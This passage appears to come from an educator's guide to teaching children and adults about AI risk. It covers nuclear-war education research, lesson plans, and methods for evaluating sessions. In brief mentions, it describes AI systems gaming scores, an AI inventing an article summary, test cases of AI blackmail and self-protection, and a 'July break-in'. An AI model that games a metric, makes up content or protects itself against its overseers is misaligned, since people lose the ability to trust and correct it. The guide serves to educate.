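Other surveys had no such comparison. Beardslee admits that his early questionnaire asked only about nuclear matters, so pupils knew what interested the researchers. His samples weren't representative either. The soundest figures in his review come from yearly surveys of more than 16,000 American students in their last year of school. Among boys, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, so a figure only a few years old could be badly out of date.

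Worry also didn't always mean distress. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* found that concern about nuclear war and despair about it were barely correlated. Students with more concern tended to be more interested in government and more likely to think they could influence it. In the Californian survey, the most worried pupils scored better on self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, the pupils who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness. A teacher therefore can't assume that a calm class is better off than a worried one.

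Beardslee found no study that had shown the nuclear threat causing mental illness, but no large study had examined the question. A later Finnish study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, gives more reason for caution. It followed adolescents first surveyed shortly before the 1991 Gulf War and linked their fear of nuclear war to common mental disorders five years later. A study of this kind cannot prove the causal claim in its title, since something else could have made the same people both fearful and ill. It also did not test the effect of lessons, which might either reduce fear or increase it.

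### Did teaching raise or lower distress?

Schell's thesis comes closest to a direct test. She surveyed 199 seventh-graders, aged about 12, before and after schools in Burnaby, near Vancouver, tried out a new course on peace and nuclear issues. Some took the course and others served as a comparison group. Those who took it became marginally more anxious, and their sense of personal control rose significantly. A similar course for university students produced no significant changes in the 52 people she surveyed.

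The pupils felt less helpless, which may be worth a little anxiety, but some of that improvement may have been false reassurance. One of Schell's measures was whether pupils thought they personally could help prevent nuclear war, and a twelve-year-old has very little power to do that. She also studied only one course in one place.

Albert's (1989) undergraduate thesis from Oregon, *Nuclear war anxiety and education*, found even less effect. It compared junior-high pupils who had taken a class on nuclear war with others who hadn't. The groups generally didn't differ in optimism, active hope, pessimism or powerlessness, though pupils who had taken the class tended to repress the subject less. Pupils who were already more willing to think about nuclear war may have been more likely to take the class.

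How teachers taught may have mattered. According to Education Week (1986), Stanford researchers David Grossman and Hans Weiler found that students learned more about nuclear and international issues in classrooms that encouraged discussion. This finding is about learning, not distress, and teachers who encourage discussion may also be better in other ways.

Children's hopeful answers may not show that teaching worked. In one survey of 293 Soviet children, nearly all had taken part in official peace education. Nuclear war was their greatest worry, yet 75% were optimistic about preventing it, compared with 25% of American children. Teaching may have given them hope, or they may have learned what their government wanted them to say. Some came from a camp for outstanding children, so they weren't typical.

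Talking about nuclear war at home didn't reliably calm children either. Schell describes a 1964 study in which children whose families discussed it more often were more anxious about it, though anxious children may have started more of the conversations. Still, parents would do better to answer questions when they come up than to bring up extinction regularly.

These studies don't support a strict age limit. Many children already knew about the danger by 12, and in two small studies, teaching either made them slightly more anxious or didn't change their anxiety. But nobody had properly tested lessons on children under 11, and the Burnaby result suggests they could cause some extra worry. So a school could sensibly set a minimum age, perhaps 11, for teachers to bring up extinction, and still have them answer questions about it from children of any age.

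### How worried are children about AI?

AI is already a familiar part of childhood. Staff who ran an AI programme at British science centres in early 2026 found that even children in the first years of primary school had used AI tools, and that uncertainty and a lack of trust already shaped their attitudes, according to the Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national 'Demystifying AI' programme* (2026).

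A teacher planning a lesson needs to know about her own class. A few days beforehand, she can hand out blank cards and ask pupils to answer two questions anonymously. The first is "What, if anything, worries you about the future?" Once they have answered, she reveals the second, "What have you heard about AI?" The Californian survey shows why the order matters. If she asked about AI first, some pupils would list it as a worry just because she had mentioned it.

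If two cards out of 28 mention extinction, she can cover it in a few minutes and offer to talk more afterwards. If 15 do, she should give it more time.

### What adults bring with them

Adults bring their own worries, most of which aren't about extinction. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to describe in their own words what they feared and hoped for from AI. The sample matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

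| Fear | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 |
| Irresponsible use by companies, countries or criminals | 66 |
| More misinformation | 55 |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | 49 |
| Less inventive thinking | 42 |
| Decisions nobody can explain | 27 |
| Bias | 26 |
| Overreliance on AI | 20 |
| AI gaining consciousness | 19 |
| Loss of privacy | 17 |
| More global conflict | 17 |
| Less social contact | 11 |

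According to the paper's opening summary, the public fears AI getting out of control, but survey respondents mentioned lost jobs almost three times as often. A speaker who read only the summary might plan the evening around the less common concern. The survey was done before the July break-in, so people might mention loss of control more often now.

Many of the fears were personal. One person who worked in healthcare worried about being blamed for an AI system's wrong diagnosis. Another mentioned programs that copy the voices of loved ones. People who knew less about AI had much the same fears as people who knew more, but described them more simply and in terms closer to their own lives. Participants were slightly more hopeful than fearful on average, scoring 0.8 on a scale from −10 (all fear) to 10 (all hope). Their most common hope, with 74 mentions, was for better medicine and other social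 services. A speaker who asks only about fears will therefore get a distorted picture of what the audience thinks.

### What real programmes do, and what they report

In *AI Safety & Libraries*, its training slides for library staff, the AI Safety Awareness Project reports more than 50 workshops for over 1,000 library users, or about 20 people per workshop. These self-reported figures measure attendance rather than learning.

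The project's public talk, *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (AI Safety Awareness Project, 2026), begins by explaining that developers train AI systems rather than write their rules. It then covers recent progress, benefits such as detecting tumours, and a CivAI demonstration of how AI makes existing problems worse. Next, the speaker turns to human-level AI and asks the audience whether anyone should build it. The talk ends with superintelligence and loss of control. Throughout, the audience guesses the answers to forecasting questions before the speaker reveals what forecasters on the website Metaculus think.

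A session leader could borrow much of this, especially the open question and the guessing. But the slide with the first forecast, 99%, labels it the "actual" market or community answer, which could make a forecast look like a fact. After a talk to older people in Seattle, AgeWise King County told its readers there is an 80% chance that an AI system will copy itself across the internet like a virus before 2030, without saying this was a forecast. It also called AI's potential "scary". A better label for every forecast would be "what one group of forecasters thinks today".

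The end of the talk is closer to campaigning than teaching. It moves from two slides of warnings by experts and politicians to two forecasts of disaster, each given an 80% chance, and then to suggestions that include calling a senator. One of the warning slides gives researchers' average estimate of the chance of extinction, 14.4%, but neither includes a sceptic's reasons. Another slide describes today's AI systems as protecting themselves "in real life", but its examples, including the blackmail, come from tests.

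The science centres' programme, Demystifying AI, largely took the opposite approach. Between January and April 2026, it reached 70,021 people through 15 organisations across all four UK nations. Children trained a program to recognise cats, looked for bias in AI-made pictures and explored a large textile map showing hidden uses of AI in Bristol. More than 180 researchers and other professionals came to talk with visitors.

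Upton (2026), in *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?*, reports that 75% of participants said they understood AI's strengths and limits better. She managed the programme, but an outside evaluator assessed it. The share who saw a benefit to the public rose from 52% to 68%, while negative views fell from 32% to 10%. The Association for Science and Discovery Centres gives the last figure as 11% and adds that these answers about benefits came from only three of the 15 centres.

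The questions were about whether people could see how AI benefits the public or their own community. The programme aimed partly to strengthen public trust, and it may have done so. But the result isn't evidence of understanding, just as a rise in fear after the AI Safety Awareness Project's talk wouldn't be.

The centres' practical arrangements are easier to recommend. The centres paid for some visitors' transport, held quieter sessions for neurodivergent people, and designed activities that people could join at different levels. Many visitors were more interested in how scientists use AI than in everyday uses such as ChatGPT, which staff had expected them to care about most.

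The AI Café at Auburn University in Alabama relies mostly on conversation. The historian Xaq Frohlich, the computer scientist Cheryl Seals and the journalism lecturer Joan Harrell run it for local people. Auburn University's *AI for good* describes a November event where people discussed questions such as when using AI is acceptable and what kind of work they want to support. They worried about privacy, creativity, critical thinking, bias and plagiarism, and hoped for a better quality of life.

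Frohlich sensibly says he wants to avoid telling people that AI is good or bad, and starting with people's own work suits an audience worried about jobs. But he also presents AI as another technology whose impact people overestimate, which is one side of an open question. Seals reassured people by recalling that the world was supposed to end in 1999. One false alarm is a poor reason to dismiss a later warning, and engineers had spent years fixing the date problem behind the 1999 fears. The university's account contains impressions of the evening but no measure of what anyone learned.

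### A 50-minute lesson for 14-year-olds

After this lesson, pupils should be able to explain how a system can score well and still do harm, say that experts disagree about extinction, and name the person to tell about a fake picture. The lesson uses no AI tools, so it also works in schools that ban them. When collecting the anonymous cards a few days earlier, the teacher warns pupils that the lesson will cover fake nudes and extinction, and that anyone may sit out either part.

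| Minutes | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read out four or five things from the cards, leaving out anything that could identify a pupil. The class sorts them into "happening now" and "might happen". | Pupils see that you have listened. They also separate deepfakes from extinction before anyone discusses either. |
| 5–20 | Play the cleaning-robot game with the first rule only, then ask what the owner forgot to ask for. | The later parts depend on this idea. Fifteen minutes is enough for one rule, and the game is fun rather than frightening. |
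| 20–25 | Describe the AI system that made up a summary of a missing article. Ask what its makers wanted, what they scored and what it did. | The game alone can't show that real systems do this. |
| 25–33 | Describe the July break-in in two minutes. Then say that some leading researchers fear AI could cause human extinction and others think it very unlikely, and give one good reason for each view. Pause for questions. | The most frightening fact comes in the middle, so pupils have time to react before they leave. |
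| 33–41 | In pairs, then together: "When would it be easy to switch off an AI system, and when might it be hard?" | Pupils can use both the game and the break-in, and can reach different conclusions. |
| 41–46 | Explain what to do if a fake nude appears: don't forward it, and tell a named member of staff. Say that this won't prevent extinction, which is a job for adults. | This is the danger they are most able to do something about, and they shouldn't mistake the advice for an answer to a different problem. |
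| 46–50 | Everyone writes how a hospital's AI system could shorten a waiting list without helping patients, and may add a private question. | The new case shows who has understood. The private question gives a worried pupil a way to say so without speaking up in class. |

If the game overruns, the teacher can shorten the discussion of the off switch but should keep the advice on fake pictures, because a pupil may need it that week. It's best not to hold the session in the last lesson on a Friday, since a pupil who starts worrying that evening would have to wait until Monday to ask about it.

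For a class of 11-year-olds, the teacher could cut the account of extinction to two sentences and use the time saved for a second rule in the game. For 9-year-olds, she could replace everything after minute 25 with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and a family code word.

### A 90-minute evening for parents

Parents need help with their own worries as well as their children's. They also know more about their own jobs than the speaker does, and this plan draws on that knowledge. The invitation should say that the evening is for adults only and covers scams, fake pictures, jobs and the argument about extinction.

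| Minutes | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Each person writes one worry and one hope about AI on separate notes and sticks them on the wall. The speaker says who she works for and who paid for the evening. | The speaker finds out what people care about before choosing what to emphasise. Asking for hopes avoids implying that everyone ought to be afraid. |
| 10–25 | Explain training in five minutes. In threes, people discuss how an employer might score an AI system that did part of their job, and what the score would miss. Admit that nobody can promise which jobs will last. | Jobs were the commonest fear in the American sample. People also learn how a measurable stand-in goes wrong, from an example they know better than the speaker does. |
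| 25–40 | Show a harmless fake picture of a volunteer who agreed beforehand. Explain voice cloning, then have pairs practise asking for a code word and ringing back. | Parents can use this the same night, and practising is harder to forget than a leaflet. |
| 40–45 | Break. | People who came only for advice on scams can leave politely, and others can ask something in private. |
| 45–60 | Describe the July break-in and say what it does and doesn't prove. Then give the best case for fearing extinction and the best case for doubting it, with equal care. | A real event gives people something to examine. Separating it from the forecast stops one from standing in as proof of the other. |
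| 60–72 | Small groups list the steps from misalignment to extinction and choose the one they find least likely. | People have to think about the argument instead of deciding which expert they like. Nobody needs to agree. |
| 72–84 | In pairs, one parent plays a child who has heard that robots will kill everyone. The other asks what the child has heard, then gives a short, true answer. They swap. | Half of the Californian teenagers had never discussed nuclear war with their parents. A parent who has said the words once may find them easier at home. |
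| 84–90 | Return to the wall and answer one or two worries that nobody has mentioned. Give the name of the member of staff who deals with fake pictures. | People leave knowing whom to ring, and the speaker has kept her promise to use their notes. |

Parents will disagree about how much to tell their children, and the speaker shouldn't try to settle the question. But she can point out that children often hear about frightening subjects elsewhere before their parents bring them up.

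Community groups can use the same plan with a different ending. A group of pensioners could practise responding to a second scam, such as a call from a fake bank, instead of a child's question. A group of recent immigrants may need an interpreter, which roughly doubles the time for each explanation, so the speaker should drop a topic rather than talk faster. A library talk also attracts strangers who may never come back, so the speaker should put anything essential in the first half and leave a printed page of advice.

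### Preparing a teacher who isn't technical

Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers, thought many teachers weren't equipped to lead discussions of nuclear issues and wanted the state to train them. Few teachers can wait for state training, but the following preparation takes a little under three hours and requires no programming.

1. Explain the five ideas about AI risk to a friend, using the shop's chatbot as the only example. If the friend gets lost, change the explanation. (60 minutes)
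2. Play the cleaning-robot game with real paper and a real bin. (30 minutes)
3. Say aloud the sentence about extinction and your answer to "Are we all going to die?" (20 minutes)
4. Check the facts about any recent event, and whether anything important has happened since. (20 minutes)
5. Tell the head teacher, the person responsible for child protection and the parents what you will cover. Ask whether any pupils need extra care. (30 minutes)

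The third step is easy to skip. Beardslee argues that adults who teach children about nuclear war must first come to terms with it to some extent themselves. This is a psychiatrist's opinion rather than a research result, but a class will notice if the teacher's voice shakes. A teacher who finds the subject too upsetting can ask a colleague to teach those eight minutes.

It also helps to prepare for common objections. The AI Safety Awareness Project warns library staff to expect the questions below. The answers are only suggestions.

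| Question | A short answer |
|---|---|
| Isn't AI just autocomplete? | "Chatbots do work by predicting text. But developers can connect them to tools, so what they write can also run a program or send an email." |
| It makes silly mistakes, so why worry? | "A system can be bad at one thing and very good at another. And mistakes matter more if nobody is checking." |
| Isn't it all hype? | "Some of it is. But the July break-in happened, and you can judge it without believing any company's predictions." |
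| Can't we just turn it off? | "Usually, yes. It's harder if nobody has noticed what it's doing, or if it has copied itself somewhere else." |
| Shouldn't we focus on the harm it's doing now? | "That's a reasonable view, and it's why we're spending so much time on scams and fake pictures." |

Teachers can't prepare for every question. "I don't know, but I'll find out by Thursday" is a good answer if they keep the promise.

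### Afterwards

Most people will stop thinking about the lesson once they get home, but the teacher should plan for those who don't. In Schell's study, the children who were most anxious in general were also the most anxious about nuclear war. A school counsellor will often know which children are generally anxious. The teacher can speak to them privately before the lesson, describe what it will cover and let them choose whether to attend. If the teacher excluded them without asking, they would still hear about it from their friends.

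The teacher should read the written answers before the end of the school day if possible, and talk privately with anyone who sounds distressed. She can set aside five minutes in the next lesson for questions from pupils who took a day or two to start worrying. Two weeks later, she can ask colleagues whether any of the pupils seems to be sleeping badly or has stopped working.

Loud jokes and silence are both hard to interpret. The Toronto pupils who reported no fear but felt the most helpless would have been easy to miss. Asking something like "Does it seem worth making plans?" may reveal more than asking "Are you scared?"

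Some pupils will want to talk to a professional. In the Toronto survey, 16% said they had sought counselling or advice at school about nuclear war. The school's counsellor should know what the lesson covered so that a pupil who asks about the July break-in doesn't have to explain it first.

A lesson on deepfakes may lead a pupil to reveal that someone has made a fake nude of her. The teacher should thank her for speaking up, explain who else has to know, and contact the person responsible for child protection the same day. The teacher shouldn't promise to keep it secret or ask to see the picture.

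Adults can be just as upset and may be less willing to show it in front of their neighbours. The speaker at a parents' evening or library talk can stay for 20 minutes afterwards and give out a contact address. If someone says they have been lying awake over this for weeks, the speaker should encourage them to see a doctor instead of trying to argue them out of the worry.

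## Measuring whether a session worked

The people who stay behind to talk after a session are usually the most enthusiastic or the most upset, so they give the speaker a poor idea of how it went for everyone else. A short survey of the whole audience is better, as long as it measures whether the session achieved its purpose.

### Five outcomes to keep apart

A session can change what people understand, how well calibrated their confidence is, how much they worry, how much they feel they can do about the risk, and what they do later. Each outcome needs its own question, and it is easy to pick one that measures something else.

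| Outcome | A question that measures it | A question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "How could a hospital's AI system shorten the waiting list without helping patients?" | "How well do you understand AI?" |
| Calibration | "Is this statement true or false, and how sure are you?" | "Do you feel more confident about AI now?" |
| Worry | "In the past week, has worry about AI stopped you sleeping or working?" | "Is AI dangerous?" |
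| Efficacy | "What would you do first if a friend found a fake nude of herself, and would it help?" | "Do you feel empowered?" |
| Later behaviour | Two weeks later: "Have you agreed a code word with anyone at home?" | "Do you plan to agree a code word?" |

The best test of understanding is to ask pupils about an unfamiliar case. A pupil who says that AI is dangerous has given her opinion, which doesn't show that she understands the risks or that she is afraid.

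You can check calibration only on questions with known answers. A pupil who says she is 90% sure of her true-or-false answers on average, but gets 60% right, is overconfident by 30 percentage points. You can't learn much about one pupil from four questions, but 28 pupils answering four each give 112 answers, enough for a rough idea of the class. Newcomers at the Harvard event became more confident, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask them anything that could show whether they had become more accurate.

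### Why a rise in concern isn't success

*Distress* here means worry that disrupts someone's sleep, schoolwork or friendships. It matters most in combination with understanding.

| | No more distress than before | More distress than before |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands better** | The session did what it was for. | She has learned something that upsets her and needs support. |
| **Understands no better** | She may be bored, or falsely reassured. | The session frightened her and taught her nothing. |

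An organiser can't tell whether a session worked from a rise in concern or confidence alone. A pupil may be more concerned because they understood the risk or only because they had a fright, and someone can feel more confident after hearing that experts have everything under control.

Class averages also don't show which pupils became distressed. In a class of 20, ten pupils might understand more after the lesson and ten might be more distressed. If the distressed pupils are the ten who didn't follow the explanation, the teacher should explain it better. If they are the ten who did, she should spend more time on what people are doing about the problem and on whom to talk to. The averages are the same in both cases, so to tell which it is, she has to match each pupil's answers from before and after the lesson.

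### A day of workshops in Australia

A study of school workshops in Australia shows how much an evaluation can miss without that matching. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, evaluated one-day workshops by Day of AI Australia, a charity that provides free lessons about AI. Pupils aged 12 to 17 at three government schools filled in paper surveys at the start and end of the day. In between, they had lessons on how AI works and on its ethics, followed by either two lessons on privacy, deepfakes and misinformation or one on careers.

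The researchers analysed 205 surveys from before the workshops and 163 from after. The surveys were anonymous and could not be paired, so the study compares the two sets of responses rather than tracking individual pupils.

| What pupils rated | Size of the change (*r*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Their knowledge about AI | .445 | below .001 |
| Their understanding of how AI systems are trained | .399 | below .001 |
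| Their understanding of AI bias and errors | .302 | below .001 |
| Worry that AI will affect their job | .106 | .049 |
| Belief that AI's effect on society will be positive | .094 | .090 |

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size (*r*) of .1 is small, .3 is medium and .5 is large. The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. If you picked one survey at random from before the session and one from after, the later survey would have the higher knowledge rating about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

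Bergh and colleagues report a change in worry about jobs but don't say whether worry rose or fell. If you picked one survey from before the session and one from after, the survey from the more worried group would show the higher rating only about 56% of the time. The minus sign on the test statistic doesn't settle the direction, because ratings that clearly rose have one too. The change may also be due to chance. The researchers tested five questions about attitudes, and if no attitude had changed and the questions were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05.

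The results are consistent with pupils learning a lot about AI without becoming more afraid of it, but they can't establish that this happened. The pupils rated their own knowledge, and none of the questions were about fear or lost sleep. Someone can expect AI to be good for society and still be terrified of one thing it might do.

"Safety" in these lessons also included deepfakes, misinformation and personal data. The study is mildly encouraging about teaching those subjects, but it does not show how a fourteen-year-old reacts to learning about misalignment or extinction.

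The best evidence of learning comes from a question with right answers. Pupils ticked the products they thought used AI, and the share who ticked Netflix rose from 38.5% to 65.6%. The shares who ticked a calculator (28.8% to 30.1%) and a microwave (10.2% to 11.0%) barely changed. If pupils had just started ticking more boxes, the calculator and microwave shares should have risen too. Any teacher can do the same by adding a few wrong options that an eager pupil might tick.

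The study also shows how easily an evaluation can leave out efficacy. Before the workshops, only 34.1% of pupils said they would know what to do if someone made a deepfake of them. A safety lesson should raise that figure, but Bergh and colleagues don't report what it was afterwards.

### Tests and questionnaires

Most published measures of AI literacy ask people to rate themselves. A mid-2024 review found 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-ratings and three tested people, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026). Verí combined three studies that gave the same adults both kinds of measure and found an average correlation of 0.055, close to zero. All three studies came from a single research programme, and some of the figures in the largest are not quite consistent with each other. Even so, people who think they know a lot about AI don't seem to do much better on tests.

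Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found that teachers' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, 288 teachers in Taiwan rated themselves on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions. Some groups clearly overestimated themselves, while others underestimated themselves. In the French workshop study, Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their scores on the science problems.

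Several proper tests now exist.

- The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test has 20 multiple-choice questions. In the study that introduced it, Verí reports, scores predicted how well students did on tasks with AI better than their own ratings did.
- AICOS-S, a 12-question test for adults, comes with results from 2,131 German speakers, whose median score was 8.
- Chiu, Chen and colleagues, in *Developing and validating measures for AI literacy tests*, tried out theirs on 2,390 pupils in grades 7 to 9, roughly ages 12 to 15.
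- *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals* offers 25 questions that its developers checked on 186 American teachers, so it may suit a parents' group.

These tests are useful for a course on AI in general. But AICOS-S, for example, covers ethics, generative AI, and understanding, using, creating and detecting AI. It has no section on misalignment or loss of control, so a pupil could learn a lot about either without her score changing.

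Shortening a long test is risky too. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) describes a ten-question version of the 20-question test for vocational students. Its reliability, which measures how consistently the questions rank people, was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A score of 0.63 is tolerable for comparing large groups but too low for judging one pupil.

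Questionnaires about AI anxiety often miss the fears that a session on AI risk might cause. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) used 11 statements from the AI Anxiety Scale with secondary-school students. Some were about learning, such as "I feel anxious when I have to learn how to use AI technologies/products", and the rest came from a section on job replacement. A pupil who enjoys using chatbots but lies awake thinking about extinction could get a low score. Students agreed most strongly that AI might make us "even lazier", which someone could believe without feeling anxious.

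General attitude scales mix beliefs and feelings in a similar way. On the scale Kasinidou and colleagues used in Cyprus, both "Organizations use AI unethically" and "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of AI" count as negative attitudes. The overall score hardly changed during the course, but agreement with the first statement rose from 3.66 to 3.81 out of 5. With either kind of questionnaire, it helps to look at the individual answers as well as the total.

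For misalignment, the best measure is probably an open question that the teacher marks with a *rubric*, a short guide to what earns each mark. Clerc and colleagues marked pupils' science answers 0 for incorrect, 1 for partly correct and 2 for correct. The same scale works for answers about the hospital's waiting list.

| Mark | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no way for the system to succeed on paper and fail in practice. | "It might get hacked." |
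| 1 | Gives a way, but doesn't connect it to the score. | "It could delete people from the list." |
| 2 | Gives a way and explains why the score rewards it. | "It gets points for a shorter list, so it could delete people without treating them." |

Two people should mark some of the answers separately to see whether they agree. In the French study, human markers agreed fairly well on a sample of about 10% of the answers (0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what you'd expect by chance). After checking that an AI model marked as well as a person, the researchers had it mark the full set. A teacher with 28 answers doesn't need an AI model to mark them, and shouldn't paste pupils' private worries into a chatbot.

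### How a survey can mislead you

Self-ratings can change for reasons unrelated to learning. *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (Renzella, Bergh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed pupils at two mixed schools before and after the same kind of workshop. Boys initially rated their understanding of how AI is trained at 3.00 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for girls. After the workshop, the girls' average had risen by 0.67 and the boys' by 0.29. The girls may have learned more, or the boys may have overrated themselves at the start and then learned how much they had missed, which would hold their ratings down. A test could help distinguish these explanations.

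Pupils also like to please, so most will say yes if the person who has just given them an enjoyable day hands out a form asking whether they learned anything. In Australia, the charity's own staff gave out and collected the forms. A class teacher could do it instead, after telling pupils that criticism is useful and that nobody will mark them on their opinions.

The people who choose to attend a session, and those who stay to the end, differ from the people who don't. In Bergh and colleagues' study, 35 pupils didn't hand in a second survey. Suppose 200 pupils rate their knowledge at 2.5 on average before a session, and the 35 who leave early rated theirs at 1.5. The other 165 averaged 2.7 from the start, so the average rises by 0.2 even if nobody learns anything. If each pupil writes the same code on both forms, the teacher can avoid this error by comparing only pupils who filled in both,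 though she still won't know how much the others learned.

Without a comparison group, you also can't separate the effect of the lesson from everything else that happened that week. Pupils may do better on a second survey because they have seen the questions before, and a frightening news story could raise worry in the whole school. A teacher with two similar classes can survey both, teach one, survey both again and then teach the other. Suppose the average mark rises from 0.6 to 1.3 in the class that had the lesson and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the class that is waiting. The best estimate of the lesson's effect is the first class's gain of 0.7 minus the waiting class's gain of 0.3, which is 0.4.

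A follow-up after two weeks is more informative about distress and behaviour than anything a teacher can collect on the day. A survey in the last five minutes of a session can't measure what people later remember, what they do, or whether they start worrying at bedtime.

### How many people you need

Small groups give unreliable results, and a short calculation shows how unreliable. If you compare two equal groups, the number of people you need in each is roughly

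*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference you hope to detect, in the same units as in the fear-appeal studies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, which means that if the difference really is that big, four out of five such studies would detect it.

For a *d* of 0.3, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people in each group and 350 altogether. Detecting a difference half as big would take four times as many people.

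A comparison of two classes of 28 can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.75. Renzella and colleagues found smaller rises in self-rated knowledge after the Australian workshops, 0.63 for boys and 0.57 for girls. Changes in anxiety may well be smaller still. In the COVID-19 experiment, the more worrying wording raised anxiety by 0.25, and a new study would need about 250 people in each group to detect that. So a teacher who surveys two classes and finds "no significant increase in anxiety" has learned very little about whether the session made students more anxious.

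The larger Australian study could also easily have missed a small change in how pupils felt. With 205 surveys before and 163 after, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Matching each person's answers from before and after the session makes a change much easier to detect. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 88 people who answer both times are enough to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations. Without a comparison group, detecting a change still doesn't show that the session caused it.

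### A one-page evaluation

This form takes pupils about eight minutes. They first fill it in a few days before the lesson, after writing their anonymous cards, then again at the end of the lesson and two weeks later. The questions are untested, so a teacher should try them on a few people first.

| Question | When | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How worried are you about AI right now, from 0 to 10? | All three times | A change of several points |
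| 2. In the past week, how often has worry about AI stopped you sleeping, working or enjoying yourself? (Never / once or twice / most days) | Before and two weeks later | Any move towards "most days" |
| 3. A hospital trains an AI system to shorten its waiting list. How could it succeed without helping patients? | All three times, with a different case each time | 0 to 2 marks |
| 4. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Name one thing they disagree about and give a reason on each side. | All three times | 1 mark for a real disagreement, 1 for two sensible reasons |
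| 5. True or false, and how sure are you, from 50% to 100%? (a) Programmers write every rule a chatbot follows. (b) AI has to be conscious to do harm. (c) An AI system can score well without doing what its makers wanted. (d) AI can do harm without a body. | All three times | Average confidence compared with the percentage right (only c and d are true) |
| 6. A friend finds a fake picture of herself going round the school. What would you do first, and how sure are you that it would help, from 1 to 5? | All three times | Whether the action is one you taught, as well as the confidence |
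| 7. What, if anything, have you done or talked about because of the lesson? | Two weeks later | Specific actions, not intentions |

Question 3 needs two more cases. In one, a bus company could train a system to make buses leave on time, which the system could do by leaving passengers behind. In the other, a delivery firm could reward a system for parcels marked "delivered". The teacher should print three versions of the form with the cases in different orders. Otherwise, an easy last case will make it look as if pupils have made progress.

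Each pupil draws a number from a hat, copies it into a planner and writes it on all three forms. This lets the teacher match the forms without knowing whose they are. But she also can't tell which pupil is losing sleep, so the private question at the end of the lesson should be on a separate slip that pupils can sign.

Before marking, she should shuffle all the forms together and cover the dates, because it's hard to mark an answer fairly when you hope it will be better than the last one. She should also write down in advance what result would make her change the lesson, such as "Fewer than half the class get 2 marks on the new case."

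Finally, she can count pupils instead of averaging scores. Suppose 24 of 28 hand in both the first form and the last.

| Two weeks later | Worry disrupts life no more than before | Worry disrupts life more than before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 marks on question 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 mark on question 3 | 8 | 1 |

Thirteen pupils understand the idea and are coping. Another eight need a new explanation, which a cheerful class discussion might not have revealed. Three pupils are more distressed than before. Since the forms don't show who they are, the teacher should remind the whole class who they can talk to. She shouldn't assume that the four missing pupils are fine.

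With only 24 pupils, these numbers can help her improve the lesson but can't prove that it works elsewhere.

### The missing trial

A single search of arXiv, a website for research papers, covered work from 2024 onwards and found no trial that taught people under 18 about misalignment and measured both their understanding and their anxiety. It left out psychology and education journals, so such a trial may exist.

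A randomised trial would need more pupils than the earlier formula suggests, because schools usually have to assign whole classes, and classmates share a teacher and influence one another. If 5% of the variation in scores comes from differences between classes of 28, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 27 × 0.05, or 2.35. Each of the two groups would then need about 412 pupils, or 15 classes, instead of 175 pupils. One school could hardly provide 30 classes, but an organisation that already runs workshops in many schools could draw lots to decide which classes go first.
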